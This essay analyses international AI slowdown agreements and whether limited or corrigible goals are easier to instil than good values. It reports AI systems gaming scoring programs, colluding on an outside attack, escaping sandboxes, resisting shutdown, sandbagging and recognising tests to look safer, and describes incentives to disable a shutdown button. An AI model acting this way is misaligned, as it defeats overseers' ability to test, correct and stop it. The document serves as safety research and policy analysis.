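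*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a more hopeful argument for controlling chips. In its model, the length of task that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computing power, because discovering better algorithms also depends on chips. Governments could therefore slow AI progress as a whole by slowing the growth of computing power. But the model assumes that software cannot improve explosively by itself. That assumption looks less plausible than it did in 2025, because METR found that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace of progress without faster growth in training compute.

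An agreement could limit what models can do instead of how much computing power they use, but such a limit is hard to define. OpenAI proposed setting limits by perplexity, or pretraining loss, but later stages of training can make a model much more capable without changing this figure. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger model. In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside each company. That seems sensible for American companies, but China and the United States are unlikely to admit each other's auditors to their laboratories, so counting chips may be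 the only practical check between the two countries for some time.

### How closely others follow

A leader can slow down by itself only until somebody else catches up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Downloadable models are a particular problem for any agreement because, although an agreement signed today could cover the next model, nobody can recall the copies people already have.

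Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, but this lag does not show how quickly Chinese developers would advance if American developers stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers benefit from following closely. They train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and buy data sets that become much cheaper after a few months. The article estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without this help, partly because the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power.

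If that is right, the United States could slow down considerably and stay ahead. American companies that gave up half their chips would still have eight times as many as their Chinese rivals, who would have fewer new models to imitate. The estimate depends on limited evidence about how much distillation helps. China could also use a long American slowdown to build more chips.

The US government is already trying to widen the gap. Since 19 November, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, one of these developers, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. This suggests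 that chip controls can hold back a developer that never agreed to them.

But a larger lead may not make Americans more willing to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the problem is largely psychological, because people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and treat every Chinese success as evidence that the lead is disappearing.

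### Whether rivals would keep an agreement

Carlsmith thinks the race between countries may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by rushing no matter what the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

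Score a future led by your own country 1, a future led by the rival v, extinction 0, and a shared future halfway between 1 and v. If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth

0.9 × (1 + v) / 2.

Going slowly is better whenever v is above about 0.11. A country can dislike its rival a great deal and still prefer to wait.

The same example shows how good inspections have to be. Let c be the chance that the rival cheats and gets there first, and assume that your country would win if it rushed. Waiting is then the better choice if

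(1 − c) × 0.9 × (1 + v) / 2 + c × 0.4 × v > 0.5.

If v is 0.5, a country should accept an agreement even with a 37% chance that the rival will cheat successfully. If v is 0.2, it should accept only if that chance is no more than about 9%. Inspections can therefore be far from perfect between countries that could tolerate each other's victory, but must be much better between bitter enemies.

Holding all developers back depends on leaders believing in the danger. A president who thinks rushing carries a 2% risk of extinction and going slowly carries none would wait only if v were above 0.96, and inspections cannot change that. Carlsmith expects attitudes to change as AI begins to transform the world. He also warns that a country that assumes its rival will cheat may bring about the race it fears.

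Carlsmith also describes a problem with ending a halt. Within one country, a regulator can review a company's confidential evidence that its next model is safe without showing it to competitors. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak, perhaps to a rival's hidden project. The countries could share everything, but the leader would then lose its advantage. They could refuse to approve any new models, but the halt could then never end. Carlsmith hopes that AI might someday check the evidence without revealing it, though each country would have to trust that AI.

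### What the governments have said

Neither the Chinese nor the US government welcomed Amodei's September essay, which called for a slowdown and for continued US limits on China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", though it also said all parties should work together on AI, and a Chinese state newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook. President Trump played down the idea of intervening and said "whoever wins AI, wins". The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the analyst Lizzi Lee, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

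Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two. By that estimate, the country could slow down for several months and still lead, but he gave the lead as a reason not to slow down, much as Qian would predict.

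US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders agreed in November that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The two governments' new talks cover testing methods, misunderstandings and warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

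These are useful first steps, since a government that can report an accident has some way to report a violation. But neither country has yet committed to training fewer or smaller models. Goldstein suspects that China is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to reduce the American lead. That may be true, but a country that is behind has a selfish reason to sign a halt and keep to it, at least until it catches up.

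### Threats instead of treaties

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can restrain one another without an agreement. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival's success would threaten its survival whether or not the rival kept control of the AI. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert damage to training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks or bombing. If every state expects to be sabotaged, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, and recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

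MAIM's great advantage is that it requires no trust. It might also help a treaty, because countries could agree to build their data centres where the others could destroy them if the agreement broke down. But Carlsmith thinks MAIM would be dangerously unstable, because it works only while nobody can defend against sabotage. Three analysts at RAND, a research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy, rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, states would attack first, on uncertain evidence and with no guarantee of stopping the project.

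David Abecassis, who helped write the treaty for MIRI, objected that states also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about AI that automates AI research, but by the time a rival is sure this has begun, it may be too late to respond. If self-improvement accelerates sharply, a spy's report could be out of date before a government had discussed it. A threshold based on the number of chips would be crossed earlier and be easier to detect, but the threat would then resemble a treaty that relied on bombing instead of inspections.

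### Plans for different amounts of time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research matches safety plans to different levels of political will. Plan A is for a world with a strong international agreement, Plan B for one where the US government treats a longer American lead as a top security priority, and Plan C for one where the leading company spends much of its own lead on safety. Plan D is for a world where the leading company takes little interest in safety but has 10 to 30 worried employees with about 3% of its computing power. The table gives his estimates from October 2025.

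| Plan | Time available for safety | Chance of this situation | Chance that AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | almost none | 45% | 45% |

He gave the remaining 15% probability to a world in which hardly anyone tries, where he put the chance of takeover at 75%. The overall risk of takeover comes to about 38%.

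On these numbers, moving from Plan D to Plan C reduces the risk by 25 percentage points, and moving from C to A reduces it by another 13. Persuading one company to use its lead well would therefore matter more than the treaty that followed. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, would probably disagree. The numbers are guesses, but the disagreement matters to anyone deciding what to work on. If a few careful months provide most of the benefit, failing to hold back China is much less disastrous.

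The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn put the world somewhere between Plans C and D. The most useful backup plans are then ones a single company can adopt quickly, such as guardrails, fallback goals, deals with AIs and automated alignment research.

### What would settle the question

Governments could test how well inspections work before negotiating over them. The United States could ask a company to hide training runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations among its ordinary work, then see how many the inspectors found. If the inspectors missed one in twenty, that might be good enough for an agreement even between fairly hostile countries. If they missed half, an agreement would need chips that report their own use, or far fewer chips.

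The new licensing rule will show how much Chinese developers depend on American technology. If their lag grows from seven months to a year or more as they lose access to rented chips and distillation, the United States has more room to slow down than most people in Washington assume. If the lag stays the same, a slowdown will need Chinese consent much sooner.

The speed at which algorithms improve will show how long any halt could last. If the 60-fold figure for yearly gains is right, somebody should match today's 10²⁶-operation models with 10²⁴ operations by early 2028. If the yearly gain is threefold, that would not happen until 2031.

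Testing whether the US and Chinese governments would accept limits is harder, because governments change what they say after a crisis. Asking each to let the other's inspectors into a single data centre would reveal more than another summit statement.

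## Whether a limited goal is easier to instil than good values

Governments can count chips without anyone instilling a goal in an AI, but most of the other plans need an AI that really pursues the goal its makers chose. An oracle has to care only about answering accurately, and a task AI has to do one job within its limits and then stop. An AI with an indirect goal has to care about what a certain process would conclude. A fallback helps only if the AI turns to it when the main goal fails. Even the plan to automate alignment research starts with an AI that does only the work it is given.

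Supporters of these plans assume that a limited goal will be easier to instil in an AI than good values, which they don't claim to know how to instil. If they are wrong, their plans will take about as long as a full solution to alignment, and so will be no use as backups.

### The case for a smaller target

A limited goal has fewer parts to get wrong. Suppose programmers have a 99% chance of getting each part of a goal right, independently of the others. They would have about an 8.5% chance (0.99²⁴⁵) of getting all 245 of Yudkowsky's human drives right, and about a 90% chance of getting a ten-part goal right.

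Leaving one value out of a broad goal can also do great harm. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so would make people live the same "best" day over and over. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close to human values could almost certainly stop the AI from acting too soon.

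A limited AI can err on the side of caution by doing nothing. If it refuses an ordinary job, such as building a bridge, because it cannot tell whether the side effects are acceptable, its owners go without the bridge. This is less reassuring when the job is to stop every dangerous AI, because doing nothing leaves the dangerous ones running.

A limited AI may also need to improve itself less, which was Goertzel's argument for his Nanny. If each rewrite of its code has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal, the goal has a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, a 37% chance of surviving a million, and almost no chance of surviving a billion.

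The limits of such a goal are hard to specify. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear of the building. Even for a wish this simple, ruling out all the terrible ways to grant it requires specifying a large share of what people value.

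### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

Some critics expected a clever AI to work out the limits for itself. They argued that if it can't see that "make people happy" rules out drugging everyone against their will, it is too stupid to outwit anybody.

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, replied in 2013 by comparing a superintelligence to a genie that knows what its master wants but doesn't care. A superintelligence would understand an instruction better than the person who gave it, but it would act on the goal it already had. Its makers have to set that goal in the seed AI, before it understands much, so they can't use the superintelligence's later understanding to help them specify it.

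Bensinger also explained why self-improvement would not fix a wrong goal. An AI has a reason to correct a false belief about physics, because true beliefs help with nearly any goal. It has no such reason to correct its goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has and see it as a loss. This applies to small goals as much as to large ones. An AI that wants to finish a job may keep working past five o'clock even though it understands that its owners want it to stop then.

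Language models have settled part of this dispute by making a goal much easier to describe. Bensinger worried that programmers would have to explain what people mean before a seed AI was clever enough to understand the explanation. Developers now train a model on an enormous amount of human writing before they train it to act, so it has usable concepts of honesty and harm early on. They can also have a model judge its own answers against written principles, then train it on those judgements.

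Understanding a goal doesn't ensure that the model adopts it. In a later note on his essay about wishes, Yudkowsky says that the essay was about what an AI would have to want, and that he never thought a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* says that nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues one particular concept among those it has. Its example is ChatGPT, which says that people shouldn't encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourages such delusions itself. Models do act on their stated principles most of the time, so training clearly instils something. But a backup plan needs the AI to keep to its goal in situations unlike any in its training.

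### An agent that people can switch off

Corrigibility is the limited goal that theorists have studied most. In the simplest version, an agent has a job and a shutdown button. It should shut down when somebody presses the button, do its job otherwise, and not try to influence whether anybody presses it. In 2015 Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong showed that these requirements are surprisingly hard to write as a utility function.

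Suppose the job is worth 10 points to the agent, and there is a 40% chance that its overseers will press the shutdown button before it starts. Its makers give it s points for shutting down when the button is pressed. For 1 point's worth of effort, the agent can disable the button or trick somebody into pressing it.

| What the agent does | Expected score | If s = 0 | If s = 10 | If s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
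| Leaves the button alone | 6 + 0.4s | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Disables it | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tricks somebody into pressing it | s − 1 | −1 | 9 | 19 |

The agent disables the button if shutting down earns nothing, and gets itself shut down if it earns 20 points. It leaves the button alone only when the award for shutting down, s, is between 7.5 and about 11.7. For a more capable agent that loses only 0.01 points by tampering with the button, that range shrinks to roughly 9.98 to 10.02. The right award also depends on how much the job is worth. If the agent finds a way to make the job worth 20, an award of 10 is no longer enough, and it disables the button.

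Soares and his co-authors examined a scheme of Armstrong's that automatically adjusts s so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anybody presses the button. The agent then has no reason to tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to keep it working. If it writes a helper program, and giving the helper a shutdown button takes any effort, it will leave the button out.

A careless version of the adjustment gives the agent a new incentive to control when people switch it off. Suppose the job is equally likely to be worth 20 points or nothing, and the agent arranges for somebody to press the button only when it is worth nothing. Every job that continues is then worth 20 points, so the scheme awards 20 for a shutdown as well, and the agent's expected score doubles from 10 to 20. None of the schemes in the 2015 paper met all the paper's requirements.

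The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed changing the agent's preferences instead of the size of the award. His agent prefers some ways of working until noon to others, and likewise for midnight, but has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at midnight. Disabling the button would take effort whichever time the agent stopped, and would only raise the chance of stopping at midnight, which it does not prefer to stopping at noon.

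In 2024 Thornley and his colleagues trained small agents this way in simple grid worlds. An agent received less reward if it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing between long and short runs more or less at random. A training method like this is more useful to today's developers than a formula, because they can reward a model but cannot write its goal. But these agents had no model of overseers or training, and an agent with no preference about when it stops may still prefer to keep its goal unchanged.

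Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, suggested in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist when its overseers halt the cancer research. An AI that wants only to keep its overseers informed and in control would work on cancer because they asked it to, and would stop when told. Harms hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and repair its remaining faults, so that small errors would shrink over time, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values would defend those values.

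That would be an advantage over good values, if it holds. But it depends on the AI being right about who its overseers are and what it means to keep them in control. If the AI is wrong about either, it may sincerely help the wrong people or correct itself in the wrong direction. It would also obey bad owners as readily as good ones.

### Written goals and learned goals

In 2011, Dai wanted a utility function that programmers could write by hand. Developers today train a neural network by rewarding good outputs, which strengthens whatever tendencies produced them. Because nobody writes the goal into the network, the hard part is finding out which goal it has learned.

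Suppose a developer rewards an agent for completing 10,000 jobs within the rules, using a scoring program that catches every violation. An agent whose goal is to do each job within the rules will earn full marks, but so will an agent whose goal is to do whatever the program will accept. Another 10,000 jobs of the same kind would not reveal which goal the agent has. The two agents behave differently only when a job is impossible to do honestly or the scoring program is easy to fool.

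The simplicity of a limited goal is less of an advantage if training can instil a different goal that is just as simple and earns the same reward. But limits are much easier to check than values. Investigators can usually establish whether an agent left its sandbox (the closed-off part of a computer system where it is supposed to work), while people don't agree on what good values are. Developers can therefore reward agents more accurately for keeping to limits, and notice sooner when an agent ignores them.

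### What agents do with limited tasks

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with agents that had narrow instructions. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

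OpenAI had given each agent a cybersecurity exercise, told it to use one permitted approach, and tried to isolate it from the other agents. The exercises' designers estimated that 30–40% of them were impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and began looking for ways to fool the scoring program. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

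These agents had understood their instructions. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others, so they weren't simply chasing their own scores. They believed the research into cheating would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. One researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations. They seem to have learned a mixture of aims that nobody at OpenAI had chosen.

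The incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied those that found the message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, and it made mistakes. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

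The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured rule-breaking more systematically by running five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity exercises with clear rules. The models cheated in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way developers train a model matters more than its ability. That is fairly good news for limited goals, because developers can change how they train a model.

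An AISI test in July went wrong in a more worrying way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) says, the model tried to get harmful code into software belonging to people unconnected with the test. It caused no real damage.

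Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often told itself, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This comes close to a direct test of Bensinger's distinction, because the researchers compared what one model knew with what it did. They found similar problems in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case.

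In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would allow a shutdown. It gave them a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then changed the instructions to say that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared in their tests.

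The DeepMind result suggests that the models interfered with shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority, and not because of any particular drive to survive. That is reassuring about those models, but in Palisade's later experiments, which used other models and wordings, models interfered in as many as 97% of runs. A safe task AI would have to comply with a shutdown even when its owners had worded the instruction badly.

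The best evidence that developers can instil a limit comes from Anthropic. In more than 1,800 test scenarios, the company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them tasks that mostly could not be solved from inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

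Misbehaviour in ordinary use seems to be much rarer. Anthropic found it in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored, and in those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. That rate is low for an assistant, but it still allows up to 100,000 cases in a billion outputs. The rate is also hard to apply to a task AI that would face its most important decision only once.

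### When a model suspects a test

Among recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 most often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

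A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model breaks the rules 39% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, its measured rate will be

0.04 × 0.39 ≈ 1.6%.

That is lower than the 3.1% Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2. So in principle the model could be better than Mythos 5 only at recognising tests, and no better at respecting limits.

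This is probably too pessimistic. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had concluded that they were simulated, so a less suspicious model might have behaved better.

Anthropic has looked for this suspicion in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, this activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers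 can't tell how far to adjust the 3.1%.

A model might also do badly on purpose. According to a company risk report described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model could hide its abilities to improve its chances of release or to avoid closer monitoring. In a backup plan, an AI that pretends to be weak is at least as dangerous as one that pretends to be obedient, because its makers may decide it needs few limits.

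### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers need tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work. They could take records of real jobs, stop each one at a point where breaking a rule would help, and let the model continue from there in a safe copy of the system. They could then mix these tests with genuine jobs and ask the model to pick out the tests. If it does no better than chance, its behaviour in the tests is much better evidence of how it behaves in real work. In 300 such tests, a model that breaks the rules 3.1% of the time would do so about nine times, and one that breaks them 39% of the time would do so about 117 times, so developers could tell the two apart even with a small study.

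Researchers can also try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more. The method is limited by how well researchers can find that activity. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection, including how well it recognises tests and controls what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers would then use the result to decide how far to trust the model's alignment tests.

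Reading the learned goal from the network would be better still. In 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one that could only talk to the model failed.

A goal that somebody planted may be much easier to find than one that arose unplanned. Jordan Taylor of AISI, speaking only for himself, thinks researchers can usually find planted goals that the model is aware of, but warns that they may be working in unusually easy conditions. Today's tools can also detect fragments that are hard to interpret. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, which lacked a tool for deleting files, emptied them instead, while its internal activity suggested guilt. The readout indicated that the model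 recognised the action as wrong, but not why it took it or what else it would do for the same reason.

A good test of such a tool would be whether it helps predict a model's behaviour. One team would train models on the same jobs in different ways. A second team would use the tool to read each model's goal from its internals, then predict what the model would do in situations that neither team had used before. If the predictions were usually right, including for models that could recognise tests, developers could stop inferring goals from behaviour alone.

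Developers could use the same models to test the premise that a limited goal is easier to instil than good values. They could train half the models to do a job within strict limits and the other half to act on broad good values, with equal effort and computing power, then put them all in unfamiliar situations. The backup plans depend on the limited models keeping to their goal more reliably than the others keep to their values, and continuing to do so as the models become more capable.
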